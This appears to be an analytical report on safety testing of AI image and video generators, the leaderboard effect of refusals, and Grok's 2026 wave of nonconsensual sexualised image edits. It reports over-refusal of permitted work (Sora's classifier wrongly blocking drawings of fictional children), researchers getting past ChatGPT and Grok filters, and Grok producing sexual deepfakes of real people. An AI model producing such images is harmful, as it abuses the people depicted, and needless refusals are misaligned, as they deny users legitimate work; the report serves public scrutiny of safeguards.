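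Google publishes no results from its tests, so outsiders have to find the failures themselves. In *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) got Nano Banana Pro to illustrate all 30 false claims they tried. The lack of published results doesn't mean that Google tests badly, since its use of separate evaluators is good practice and a company can publish many numbers from a weak test.

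xAI, the maker of Grok (now SpaceXAI), publishes the least of the three. It announced its video generator Grok Imagine 1.0 on its social network X in February 2026, as reported in eWeek's *xAI Launches Grok Imagine 1.0 Video Generator Amid Ongoing Safety Controversies* (2026), and it does not appear to have published a system card for it. There was a precedent. When the company released its chatbot model Grok 4 in July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that it came without a system card. xAI claimed to have tested the model internally but gave no details.

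Grok's terms of service, quoted in Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, include a warning that suggestive or coarse language may lead to responses with sexual situations or violence. The warning doesn't give a frequency, so outside reviews are the main evidence on Grok. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable".

### Costs in time, staff and computing

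The ten months between OpenAI's announcement of Sora in February 2024 and its release in December are a poor measure of how much testing delayed the release, because OpenAI also spent them improving the product with artists, more than 300 of whom made over 500,000 requests. The main round of outside red-teaming took up roughly the last three months, while OpenAI was still developing the product. Testing alongside development delays a release only when fixing a problem takes longer than the remaining development work. OpenAI doesn't report how often that happened.

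Outside testers and contractors such as Scale AI also cost money, and some staff costs continue after release. When OpenAI launched Sora 2 in September 2025, it was expanding its teams of human moderators, who review bullying cases, among other things. OpenAI says it also uses human reviewers for the most harmful material in the app's feed.

Most of the computing probably goes on checking ordinary requests. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products. If each one goes through the three checks in the Images 2.0 card, that is 12 billion checks a week, or about 20,000 a second. The test of Images 2.0 needed about 100,000 judgments from the grader, about as many as the checks run in five seconds. Each judgment took more computing than a quick filter, but the test would still be a tiny part of the total.

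Extra checks don't have to make a generator noticeably slower. Videos take long enough to generate that OpenAI could run some of Sora's checks during generation without adding to the wait. The checks can be extensive. Sora's child-safety classifiers examine two frames per second of video, or 40 frames in a clip of the maximum 20 seconds. Fast image generators leave less time for checks. OpenAI reports that one version of Images 2.6 can make a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds, so even the half-second check that Runway uses on live video would add about 8% if it ran separately. Still, safety checks have not stopped OpenAI from speeding up its products, since Images 2.6 is 50% faster than its predecessor.

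### Features that companies hold back

Withholding a feature reduces what a generator can make, at least for a while, whereas delays, salaries and computing only postpone its release or make it more expensive.

At Sora's launch, OpenAI let only some users upload pictures or videos of people. Artists had told the company that such uploads were a powerful tool, but they could also be used to put a real person into a fake video. Users in the trial could not upload images of minors, and Sora was open only to adults. When Sora 2 followed nine months later, OpenAI again restricted uploads of photorealistic people, along with all video uploads, and left out the feature that turns one video into another. Consenting users could still appear through a feature called cameo, but someone who wanted to animate an old photograph of a dead relative could not use it for that.

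Google DeepMind is similarly restricting Gemini Omni Flash's ability to change what a person says in a video while it works out how to offer the feature safely. The feature would help film-makers fix spoiled lines, but it would also help fraudsters fake confessions.

Some limits on access have more than one purpose. OpenAI's system card for Sora 2 lists limited invitations among its safety precautions, but the company's launch announcement said they were meant to make sure people joined with their friends. We therefore can't attribute all of the wait for an invitation to safety.

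Cautious thresholds also block uses that the rules allow. Sora's policy was to reject pictures of real children and accept harmless drawings of fictional ones. In OpenAI's test, the classifier misclassified 323 of 1,050 fictional children as real. A cartoonist trying to animate a drawing of a child would therefore have been refused about three times in ten. OpenAI also set stricter rules for Sora 2 than for its image generators because video with sound is more realistic. As a result, OpenAI may block a video of a scene that it would allow as a still picture.

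A company can sometimes charge users to remove a safety measure that makes its product less useful. Artists complained that Sora's visible watermark got in the way of their work, so OpenAI let users download videos without it if they paid. Those videos kept only the provenance metadata.

### What testing misses

However long the testing lasts, it samples an unlimited number of possible requests. Suppose one request in a million produces a harmful picture that gets past every filter. If testers sent 15,000 requests at random, as many as the generations in the main Sora campaign, their chance of seeing the failure even once would be

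$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{15{,}000}\approx 1.5\%.$$

If a generator makes 4 billion images a week, a failure that occurs once in a million images would happen about 4,000 times a week. Red-teamers find failures much more often than random testing would because they target weak points and build on whatever works. But they can only target weaknesses they suspect, and millions of users will try things the red-teamers never thought of.

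New features make red-teaming harder. A test set of 1,000 written prompts becomes a million combinations once users can add any of 1,000 photographs, and a prompt that is harmless alone can be harmful with the wrong photograph. For example, "Put her in a swimsuit" is an ordinary request when the picture shows a cartoon character but an abusive one when it shows a classmate. Good results on written prompts are therefore weak evidence that a tool for editing uploaded photos is safe. Grok's photo-editing feature is the best-known example of such a tool going badly wrong.

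In 2026, outside researchers still got past the image filters of both ChatGPT and Grok, as Axios reported. Developers therefore keep looking for misuse after release. OpenAI, for example, uses AI models and human reviewers to check conversations afterwards for dangerous biology, and it suspends some accounts that show a pattern of misuse.

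## Do models with thinner safeguards rank higher on leaderboards?

Models with thinner safeguards don't consistently rank higher. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's heavily filtered models held the top three places in one of the two main image rankings. When researchers have tested the safety of ranked models, the safer model has often had the higher rating. Refusing requests can lower a rating, but probably only by a few points on the kind of prompt most voters see. By comparison, adding sound to a video model or more than doubling the size of an image model is associated with a difference of about 80 points.

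### Who makes the claim

In *AI Image Generation Evaluation Results Released*, the University of Hong Kong's business school (HKU Business School, 2025) compared 15 text-to-image models and 7 multimodal language models, and found that some of the models with the best pictures did badly on safety. It warned that good pictures attract users while weak guardrails put society at risk, and criticised existing rankings for neglecting safety. It did not argue that weak safeguards had caused the good pictures.

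*xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that xAI's Grok Imagine 1.0 entered a video ranking in first place in early 2026. Weeks earlier, users of X had used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. The article mentions both facts without suggesting that one led to the other.

Models with thin safeguards could get higher ratings for several reasons. A company that skips safety tuning avoids the loss of detail that clumsy tuning causes. Its model also refuses less, so voters see a picture where a stricter rival returns an error. If the company tests less, it can release the model sooner and compete against older rivals. A company that is relaxed about safety may also be relaxed about copyright, and train on films and artwork that others leave out. People would then wrongly credit the thin safeguards for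 an improvement that came from the training data.

### How votes become a rating

Arena, formerly LMArena, lets members of the public type their own prompts, shows them results from two unnamed models and asks which they prefer. Its main rival, Artificial Analysis, writes the prompts itself. According to its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis screens its evaluators, who also vote without knowing which model made each picture.

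Both organisations report Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If model A has the rating $R_A$ and model B has $R_B$, the chance that a voter prefers A is

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote between them. A 100-point lead gives the higher-rated model a 64% chance, and a 400-point lead gives it 91%. Artificial Analysis fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once to find the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely.

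Only score differences within a single leaderboard are meaningful. Artificial Analysis sets the open-weight model FLUX.2 [dev] at 1000 and scores every other image model relative to it, while Arena uses a different baseline. DALL·E 3 therefore had 969 points on Arena in February 2026 but 776 on Artificial Analysis later that year. The Arena score comes from OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026), which reproduces Arena's tables.

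A safeguard can reduce a model's votes only on prompts it affects, so the choice of prompts matters. Artificial Analysis sorts its prompts by ten uses, such as advertising, product photographs, floor plans and storyboards, and by nine capabilities, such as rendering text or counting objects. It weights all the uses and all the capabilities equally and replaces some prompts every month. Few requests for a floor plan or a perfume advertisement should trigger a safety filter.

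Human anatomy is one of the nine capabilities. If filtering nudes out of the training data made bodies worse and lowered a model's rating on anatomy prompts by 50 points, its overall rating would fall by only about 6 points. It would fall somewhat more if the people in advertisements and film stills also looked worse.

Arena's users write prompts about whatever they like. About 43% of the more than 4 million prompts Arena analysed were for photorealistic or cinematic pictures. Arena now removes about 15% of prompts as noise, such as requests for a written résumé or a video. One of its examples is a request for a video of partygoers who have scrawled over an unconscious woman's body. Arena removed it because it was for a video, but a prompt for a still image of the same scene might well trigger a filter, so Arena's voters probably run into refusals more often than Artificial Analysis's do.

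Noise in the votes shrinks the rating gaps between models. Suppose one model is 100 points better than another and wins 64% of comparisons when the prompt is clear. If 15% of prompts are so unclear that voters choose at random, it wins only about 62% overall, and its measured lead falls to 84 points. When Arena removed the noisy prompts, strong models gained points and weak ones lost them, as this example would predict.

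### What a refusal costs

Suppose two models draw equally well, but one refuses a share $r$ of the prompts and the other refuses none. If every refusal counts as a loss, the stricter model wins half of the prompts it answers, or $(1-r)/2$ of the total. Putting that into the Elo formula gives a deficit of

$$400\log_{10}\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

points. Refusing 2% of prompts costs about 7 points, refusing 5% costs 17, and refusing 10% costs 35.

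Voters don't treat every refusal as a loss, however. The best evidence comes from text chatbots. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 votes comparing chatbot answers on Chatbot Arena. Pasch trained a classifier to separate ethical refusals from technical ones, such as those for lacking access to current prices. Normal answers won 36% of their comparisons and technical refusals won 16%. Ethical refusals won 8%, tied 41% and lost 51%. When the other chatbot gave a normal answer, ethical refusals won 4%.

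Many of the ties probably came from prompts that both chatbots refused, so Pasch also ran a regression that accounted for the two models, the length of each answer and how the opponent responded. An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and raised the chance of losing by 32. If a tie counts as half a win, a refusal lowers the expected score from 0.5 to about 0.15. The third column of the table applies that penalty to the same two equal models.

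| Share of prompts refused (%) | Points lost if every refusal is a loss | Points lost with the penalty seen in chatbots | Points lost if the ranking drops refused prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 17 | 12 | 0 |
| 10 | 35 | 24 | 0 |

Refusals may not be the only cause of the chatbot penalty. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, notes that Pasch made no causal adjustment, and people who send prompts that chatbots refuse may differ from other users. Kireyev instead looked for near-identical prompts that the same chatbot sometimes refused and sometimes answered, partly by chance. In seven of 13 precise estimates, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. These estimates measure whether users continue a conversation rather than how they vote, but they suggest that users dislike refusals,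 to a degree that varies by product.

The reason for a refusal and its wording also affect how people judge it. Pasch found that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that chatbots had refused on ethical grounds, and voters judged refusals of these prompts more harshly than refusals of flagged ones. Longer refusals did better with voters. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants were less satisfied with refusals than with made-up answers, but an explanation raised the average rating of infrequent refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. A bare error message from an image generator would presumably do about as badly as an unexplained refusal.

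A generator can avoid most of this penalty by drawing something harmless instead. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people judge chatbot responses and found that partly complying with a request cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. ChatGPT Images 2.5 does something similar when it responds to a harmful request with a safe picture. That picture enters the leaderboard vote like any other and can win.

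### How the leaderboards treat refusals

In these descriptions of their methods, neither organisation explains how it counts refusals. Artificial Analysis says that every comparison pairs two pictures made from the same prompt. That suggests a refused prompt leads to no comparison, in which case refusing would not lower a model's ranking. It could even raise the ranking if the model tends to refuse prompts that it would have drawn badly. Arena describes its noise filter as a way to remove unclear or misplaced prompts and does not mention refusals.

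Artificial Analysis switches off safety checks where a developer allows it, but it mentions this only for its speed tests. It generates the pictures people vote on with each model's default settings, which presumably include the normal safety checks.

It also tests the versions developers sell through their APIs, which may be less strict than the consumer products. Feldmann and Gosain (2026) found that the ChatGPT and Gemini websites moderated written answers more strictly than the APIs did. In the OVERT tests, DALL·E 3 showed the same pattern with pictures. A ranking based on APIs may therefore miss refusals that ordinary users get.

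Refusals of everyday prompts are too rare to affect a model's leaderboard rating much. OpenAI's 2025 image generator wrongly refused 0.7% of requests modelled on real use, which would lower its rating by about 2 points at most. Flux-Pro's five refusals in AtelierEval would lower its rating by a quarter of a point. Most Artificial Analysis ratings have a margin of error of 7 to 11 points either way, so both drops would be too small to detect reliably.

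Prompts on sensitive subjects could affect Arena rankings more. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of the prompts in IMPLICIT-Bench, the test built around stereotypes, while GPT Image 2 almost always returned one. If a ranking used only such prompts and counted each missing picture as a loss, Nano Banana 2's score would fall by about 75 points.

A penalty of that size would still explain only part of the gap between those two models. According to Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026), GPT Image 2 led Arena by more than 240 points in April 2026, the largest lead in the ranking's history. On Artificial Analysis, it was only 47 points ahead of Nano Banana 2 that autumn. Refusals may account for some of the difference between the two rankings, but so may their different prompts and voters.

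### Safety tests next to ratings

If thin safeguards raised ratings substantially, less safe models should tend to rank higher. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two highly rated image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, which allows one comparison. The ratings in the last row are from LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025). LMArena's table names only the developers, but a vendor's guide, WaveSpeedAI's *LM Arena Text-to-Image Rankings 2026* (2026), matches the scores to the models.

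| | Nano Banana Pro | Seedream 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe results on openly harmful prompts (%) | 60.0 | 47.9 |
| Safe pictures on prompts based on Chinese regulations (%) | 65.6 | 57.5 |
| Safe pictures under attack (%) | 54.0 | 19.7 |
| Harmful pictures under attack (%) | 27.7 | 38.3 |
| Arena rating, December 2025 | 1235 | 1147 |

Google's model was safer overall and also led by 88 points, so voters would prefer its picture about 62% of the time. The first row comes from the summary by Ma and colleagues, whose detailed results give 52% and 40%, with the same gap.

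The share of safe pictures under attack, 54.0% against 19.7%, exaggerates the difference between the models because it does not count refusals as safe. Under the stronger of two attacks, Seedream refused 58% of the prompts for nudity and Nano Banana Pro refused 2%. Seedream therefore produced fewer harmful pictures in that category (12% against 25%), and it also produced fewer violent ones (19% against 25%). It did worse overall only because it produced hateful pictures for 84% of the prompts in that category, against 33% for Nano Banana Pro. A company worried mainly about fake nudes could reasonably judge Seedream safer on this test.

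Two models from different companies can't establish a pattern. The OVERT tests add four older models. The table combines the OVERT results with ratings from Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*.

| Model | Released | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Harmful prompts handled safely (%) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | December 2024 | 29.1 | 57.5 | 915 |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | October 2024 | 35.9 | 62.2 | 890 |
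| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | October 2024 | 2.0 | 19.5 | 839 |
| DALL·E 3 (API) | September 2023 | 18.5 | 67.4 | 776 |

Stable Diffusion 3.5 refused almost nothing and was by far the least safe, yet voters preferred the two stricter models of about the same age. Stable Diffusion 3.5 outranked only DALL·E 3, which was a year older. The match between the tests and the ratings is rough, because OVERT set FLUX1.1-Pro to its strictest level and may have used slightly different versions of the other models. There is no sign among these four models that refusing less leads to a higher rating.

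In tests by HKU Business School, none of the three models that scored highest for safety was among the top four for image quality. At first, this seems to support the claim that models with thinner safeguards rank higher. To measure quality, experts compared pictures in pairs, and the researchers turned their choices into Elo ratings. ByteDance's Dreamina came first with 1,123 points, followed by Baidu's ERNIE Bot, Midjourney v6.1 and ByteDance's Doubao. The researchers scored safety separately, with prompts about crime, discrimination, copyright, privacy and other risks. GPT-4o came first with 6.04, followed by Alibaba's Qwen with 5.49 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 5.23.

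The multimodal language models, as a group, were safer than the dedicated image generators and made pictures of about the same quality, which suggests that good pictures don't depend on weak safeguards. DeepSeek's Janus-Pro did poorly on both quality and safety, so thin safeguards don't guarantee good pictures.

Research on chatbots suggests that refusals can affect votes without deciding the overall ranking. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used Arena votes to model how people choose between chatbots. Companies' closed models refused more often than open ones, but they gave better answers and kept larger market shares. On risky prompts, their refusals allowed weaker open models to compete. Image rankings could work the same way if a lightly safeguarded model gains votes on sensitive prompts but loses them on all others.

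### The image rankings in autumn 2026

The table shows selected places in a version of the Artificial Analysis ranking whose newest models date from September 2026. It doesn't include Google's Nano Banana 2.1, which came out in October, or OpenAI's Images 2.6. Prices are per 1,000 pictures.

| Place | Model | Company | Rating | Released | Price ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | OpenAI | 1195 | September 2026 | 210.70 |
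| 2 | GPT Image 2.5 Flare | OpenAI | 1189 | September 2026 | 210.70 |
| 3 | GPT Image 2 | OpenAI | 1171 | April 2026 | 211.00 |
| 4 | Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | SpaceXAI | 1153 | August 2026 | 60.00 |
| 5 | MAI-Image-2.6 | Microsoft | 1148 | August 2026 | 38.90 |
| 6 | Nano Banana 2 | Google | 1124 | February 2026 | 67.00 |
| 11 | Nano Banana Pro | Google | 1100 | November 2025 | 134.00 |
| 18 | Qwen-Image-2.1 (open weights) | Alibaba | 1035 | September 2026 | none listed |
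| 25 | Seedream 4.5 | ByteDance | 1023 | December 2025 | 40.00 |
| 29 | Grok Imagine Image | SpaceXAI | 1020 | January 2026 | 20.00 |

OpenAI's models took the first three places despite having several layers of safeguards. The strongest open-weight model, whose safeguards any user can remove, came 18th. It scored 160 points below the leader, which means voters would prefer the leader's picture about 72% of the time.

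Grok's fourth place is the best evidence in this table that models with thinner safeguards rank higher, but an earlier Grok model is evidence against it. The Grok image model from January 2026, at the height of the scandal over sexualised images, scored 85 points below GPT Image 1.5 and 80 below Nano Banana Pro, both released a few weeks earlier. The model the company released in August, after promising to stop the abuse, scored 133 points higher than the January one. The company had trained new models in the meantime, so the gain doesn't show that stricter rules helped, but weak safeguards had not been enough to put the January model near the top.

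Arena's February figures, reproduced by OpenEnvision Lab, show a similar pattern. Grok Imagine ranked fourth in text-to-image generation, 74 points behind GPT Image 1.5. In August, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reported that the company's new model ranked second, ahead of models from Google, Meta and xAI.

A model with few rules should have its largest advantage in image editing, because users often upload pictures of people and strict rules are more likely to interfere with their edits. But in February the better of Grok's two models was fifth in Arena's editing ranking, 83 points behind OpenAI's best. In Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard*, from autumn 2026, OpenAI's two newest models came first and second and Microsoft's came third.

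### Grok and the video rankings

In video, the lightly safeguarded Grok Imagine 1.0 entered Artificial Analysis's rankings in first place in early 2026, both for making videos from text and for animating a picture, according to *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*. Its results were weaker in Arena's February tables, which are based on users' votes. There, Grok led Google's Veo 3.1 by a single point at animating pictures, well within the margin of error. For making videos from text, it ranked sixth with 1357 points, against 1392 for the best version of Veo 3.1 and 1368 for Sora 2 Pro.

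Grok's lead on Artificial Analysis did not last either. Around June 2026, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 shared first place on the site's *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* with 1211 points, more than 110 ahead of Kuaishou's Kling 3.0 Omni. Grok was 11th with 1078. For videos without sound, HappyHorse led with 1357 and Grok was fourth with 1233.

OpenAI built Sora 2 to block depictions of real people who had not agreed to appear, while Grok had become notorious for sexualised pictures of people who had not consented. Despite its stricter rules, the December version of Sora 2 scored about the same as Grok in the June ranking, with 1080 points to Grok's 1078. The two products also differ in many other ways.

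The success of the new leaders from China doesn't show whether models with thinner safeguards rank higher, because none of these rankings includes a safety test. Seedance 2.0, which drew complaints from film studios over copied characters, may have had thinner safeguards than Veo, but nobody has published safety scores for Seedance, HappyHorse and Kling on a common test.

### What else moves a rating

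Leaderboards sometimes include two versions of a model from the same developer that differ mainly in one respect, so comparing them is close to an experiment. The gap between their scores is often larger than any plausible penalty for refusals.

| What differs | Versions compared | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Veo 3 with and without audio (Arena, February 2026) | 84 |
| Size | FLUX.2 [klein] with 9 billion and 4 billion parameters (Artificial Analysis, autumn 2026) | 80 |
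| Resolution | Grok Imagine Video at 720p and 480p, animating pictures (Arena, February 2026) | 22 |
| 17 months of development | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst and GPT Image 1 (Artificial Analysis, autumn 2026) | 185 |
| Refusals | A model that refuses 2% of prompts and an equal one that refuses none, if each refusal is a loss | 7 |

The two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5, which came out in the same month, are also 80 points apart. Companies rarely disclose how large their leading models are or how much computing they use for each picture. Price is a rough guide, and GPT Image 2.5 costs three and a half times as much as Grok Imagine Image 2.0. Heavy computing may therefore be a large part of why OpenAI ranks first, and it could hide a small loss of points from its safeguards.

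Release dates affect rankings because image models improve quickly. OpenAI gained 185 points between April 2025 and September 2026, or about 11 points a month. If a company's rivals improve at a similar rate, postponing a finished model for three months of safety testing means it enters the ranking about 33 points lower relative to them, nearly as much as it would lose by refusing 10% of prompts. Testing during development, as OpenAI did with Sora, avoids most of that delay.

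Skipping safety tests to release early would therefore be one of the more effective ways to gain a high rank from thin safeguards, although the advantage would last only a few months. Developers do face pressure to release early. Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025) describes OpenAI racing to catch up with Google that December. According to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*, another DeepLearning.AI article, OpenAI brought forward the release of GPT Image 1.5 after Nano Banana Pro had topped the rankings. Neither article shows that OpenAI shortened its safety tests to release sooner.

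Training data is the hardest explanation to check. In the controlled experiment with clean and unsafe training sets, unsafe images did not noticeably improve a model's pictures, so a company would gain little by keeping them. Copyrighted films and photographs may help more, because they contain skilled lighting, framing and movement that voters may reward. But a company could train on them and still block every request for a famous character, so any advantage they give doesn't depend on thin safeguards in the product itself.

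### What a clean test would look like

A clean test would rate one model with its safeguards on and off. Voters would compare the two versions on the same prompts at the same resolution, without knowing which was which. Both versions would have the same size, age and almost all of the same training, so only the safeguards could explain a difference in rating.

Measuring the effect of filters that only block requests doesn't require a vote, because these filters leave the pictures unchanged. A leaderboard could count how many of its prompts each model refuses and publish that figure next to the rating. Readers could then calculate the penalty with the refusal formula. Outsiders can already do some of this with FLUX models, because Black Forest Labs lets API customers choose how strict the filter is.

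Measuring how safety tuning affects a model's ranking requires votes, because the tuning changes the pictures. Evaluators would have to look closely, since the lost details may be easy to miss. Artificial Analysis already gives its evaluators short hints about what to check in each picture. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points, it would need about 20,000 votes comparing the versions with and without safety tuning. A difference of 17 points would take about 3,000 votes, and one of 35 points about 800. Most of the leading image models in its ranking already have between 5,000 and 18,000 votes each.

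The prompts would also need to include some sensitive but harmless requests, in roughly the proportion that real users send them. A test of only floor plans and perfume advertisements would show almost no drawback to the safeguards, and a test of only crime scenes would exaggerate it. Outsiders can run such a test on open-weight models by tuning one themselves. Only the companies behind the leading commercial models have both versions of them, as OpenAI did when it tested Sora and Sora 2.

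## What happened when Grok's image editor went out with few limits?

In eleven days around New Year 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok posted an estimated 3 million sexualised images on X, xAI's social network. Most showed women. xAI had let any user edit anyone's photograph, had no effective rule against stripping real people down to a bikini, and published the results automatically. The company then added limits in stages, but each stage left gaps. In June, reporters still found sexual deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website.

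### The "Spicy" setting

In August 2025, xAI launched Grok Imagine, which makes pictures from text and turns them into short videos. Users choose between four video presets: custom, normal, fun and spicy. In The Verge's *Grok's 'spicy' video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025), a reporter tried the spicy preset on a picture of Taylor Swift at a music festival and got a video of her tearing off her clothes until she was topless. The Independent noted that the request had not mentioned nudity.

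The reporter did not have to bypass any safeguard. A prompt filter could have blocked the combination of the famous name and a sexual preset, and an output check could have caught the bare breasts. The age check was also weak, appearing once and requiring no proof, according to the reporter's account, quoted by Common Dreams.

RAINN, the largest organisation against sexual violence in the United States, predicted what would follow in *Grok's 'Spicy' AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*. It cited The Verge's comparison of Grok with Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora, which had safeguards against sexual content and celebrity deepfakes.

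### Anyone's photograph, in one click

On 25 December 2025, Elon Musk, who controls xAI, invited people to try Grok's image editing on X. A user who hovered over a picture saw an "Edit Image" button and could type in any change. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) pointed out that the feature let users edit pictures without the owner's permission and without the person being edited receiving a notification. Users could also tag Grok's account in a reply to someone else's post, and it would post the altered picture publicly.

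For *Grok Unleashed*, a study for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. At least a quarter asked for an image. Of the replies that called on Grok, 97.5% came from someone other than the author of the original post. Bouchaud also collected 20,000 images that Grok had made for about 8,500 users. Just over half showed someone in underwear, a bikini or similarly revealing clothing. Only 6% showed a recognisable public figure, so most of the people depicted were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

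The number of images Grok posted rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026).

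*Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Grok at this point usually refused to make nude images but agreed to put people from photographs into revealing clothes. The limit on nudity therefore did little for the people being edited. Checking the finished picture would not have helped much either, because a stranger's edit can look the same as an ordinary holiday photo. Grok lacked a safeguard that looked at the request together with the source photograph and refused to undress a real person.

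Grok's request filtering was weak in other areas too. Bouchaud found that it had fulfilled openly worded requests for Nazi and Islamic State imagery, which even a simple blacklist might have stopped.

### Two weeks of limits

The first response was a post from Grok's own account, quoted on 3 January in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026): "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." Grok is a chatbot, so the post is poor evidence of what xAI's staff knew or were doing. A spokesperson for X put the responsibility on users, telling TechSpot that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would be treated as if they had uploaded it. Musk at first laughed at the pictures and praised X's growth in users, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026).

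On 9 January (still 8 January in the United States), X restricted Grok's image tools to paying users. That sharply reduced the number of images but did not change what Grok would make. Futurism reported that paying users could still use it to undress people in images, and that the web version still made graphic, nonconsensual sexual images for free. Requiring payment may deter some abusers because it makes them easier to trace, but xAI needed to limit the content itself.

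The content limit came on 14 January, after several governments had opened investigations. X said it had blocked all users, including paying ones, from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing. That block applied worldwide, but X blocked Grok from generating such pictures from scratch only where they were illegal.

This was finally the right kind of rule, and its cost to legitimate users was probably small. Someone who wants to see their own holiday photo with a different swimsuit loses a feature, as does a shop that sells swimwear. But the new rule was full of holes:

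- Grok now ignored most requests for bikinis, but Conger and colleagues found that it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.
- It still undressed men, as Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reported.
- The block covered X but not the separate Grok app and website, where people could go on making sexual images in private.

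A few weeks later, nine Reuters reporters sent Grok dozens of test requests. Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) reports that they still got sexualised images of people who had not consented.

### Counting the images

Two organisations estimated how many sexualised images Grok had posted before the limits took effect. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, randomly sampled images Grok had posted publicly on X. The New York Times classified a much larger set, chosen by date. The table also includes Bouchaud's smaller study, which did not estimate a total.

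| | CCDH | Conger and colleagues | Bouchaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| Images Grok posted | 4.6 million | 4.4 million | no estimate |
| Images classified | 20,000 | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | 20,000 |
| What was counted | sexualised people of any sex or age | sexualised women | people in minimal clothing |
| Share of images | 65% | at least 41% | 53% |
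| Estimated total | 3.0 million | at least 1.8 million | no estimate |

CCDH's method is simple. If $k$ of the $n$ images in a random sample are sexualised, and Grok posted $N$ images altogether, the estimated total is

$$\hat{K}=N\cdot\frac{k}{n}.$$

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's figures. CCDH counted 12,995 sexualised images in its sample of 20,000, which gives an estimate of 3,002,712 for the whole period. Sampling error would change that total by only about 30,000 either way.

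The estimate for children is much less precise because it depends on 101 images. Each represents about 231 in the full set, for a total of 23,338. Allowing for chance, the range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Classification errors also matter more here. Red Hot Cyber reports that CCDH used a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge realism, sexual content and age. If the model wrongly labelled 1 in 1,000 of the sampled images as sexualised children, it would add about 20 false positives to the count, unless a person caught them. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out about 9,900 cartoon images of children.

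CCDH defined sexualized images broadly. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH counted realistic pictures of people in sexual positions or situations, pictures showing sexual fluids, and pictures of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes. Musk's bikini picture and an ordinary beach scene would both qualify.

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether those images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They covered about 12% of everything Grok posted in the nine days, so chance hardly affects their result. But they left out the first and last days, when the mix of images may have been different.

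Most of the gap between 3.0 million and 1.8 million disappears when both counts are limited to women. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* gives CCDH's figure for women as almost 2 million, or about 43% of all the images. The New York Times figure is at least 41%. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal clothing were women, which comes to about 43% of the images. Three teams using different AI models all found that roughly two in five of the pictures Grok posted showed a sexualised or scantily dressed woman.

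The researcher Genevieve Oh found that Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, a figure that has been widely quoted. Indicator gives the same number for a whole day, but the hourly version is much more likely to be correct because the New York Times total works out at about 8,300 an hour.

None of these totals measures how many images were made without consent. CCDH did not look at the requests or the original pictures, so it could not tell whether an image was an edited photograph or entirely generated, whether the original was already sexual, or whether the person in it had agreed. The New York Times also classified finished images, which don't show who requested them. Some users must have edited pictures of themselves or generated people who don't exist.

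Bouchaud's 97.5% suggests that consent was often missing, but it covers every kind of reply to Grok, including ordinary questions. The detection company Copyleaks tried to count non-consensual images directly and found about one a minute in the stream it observed on 31 December, an estimate it called conservative. The true number lies between that and CCDH's 190 sexualised images a minute, and nobody has narrowed the range. Even one a minute would mean more than 1,400 non-consensual images in a day, though some might show the same person.

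### Criminal images of children

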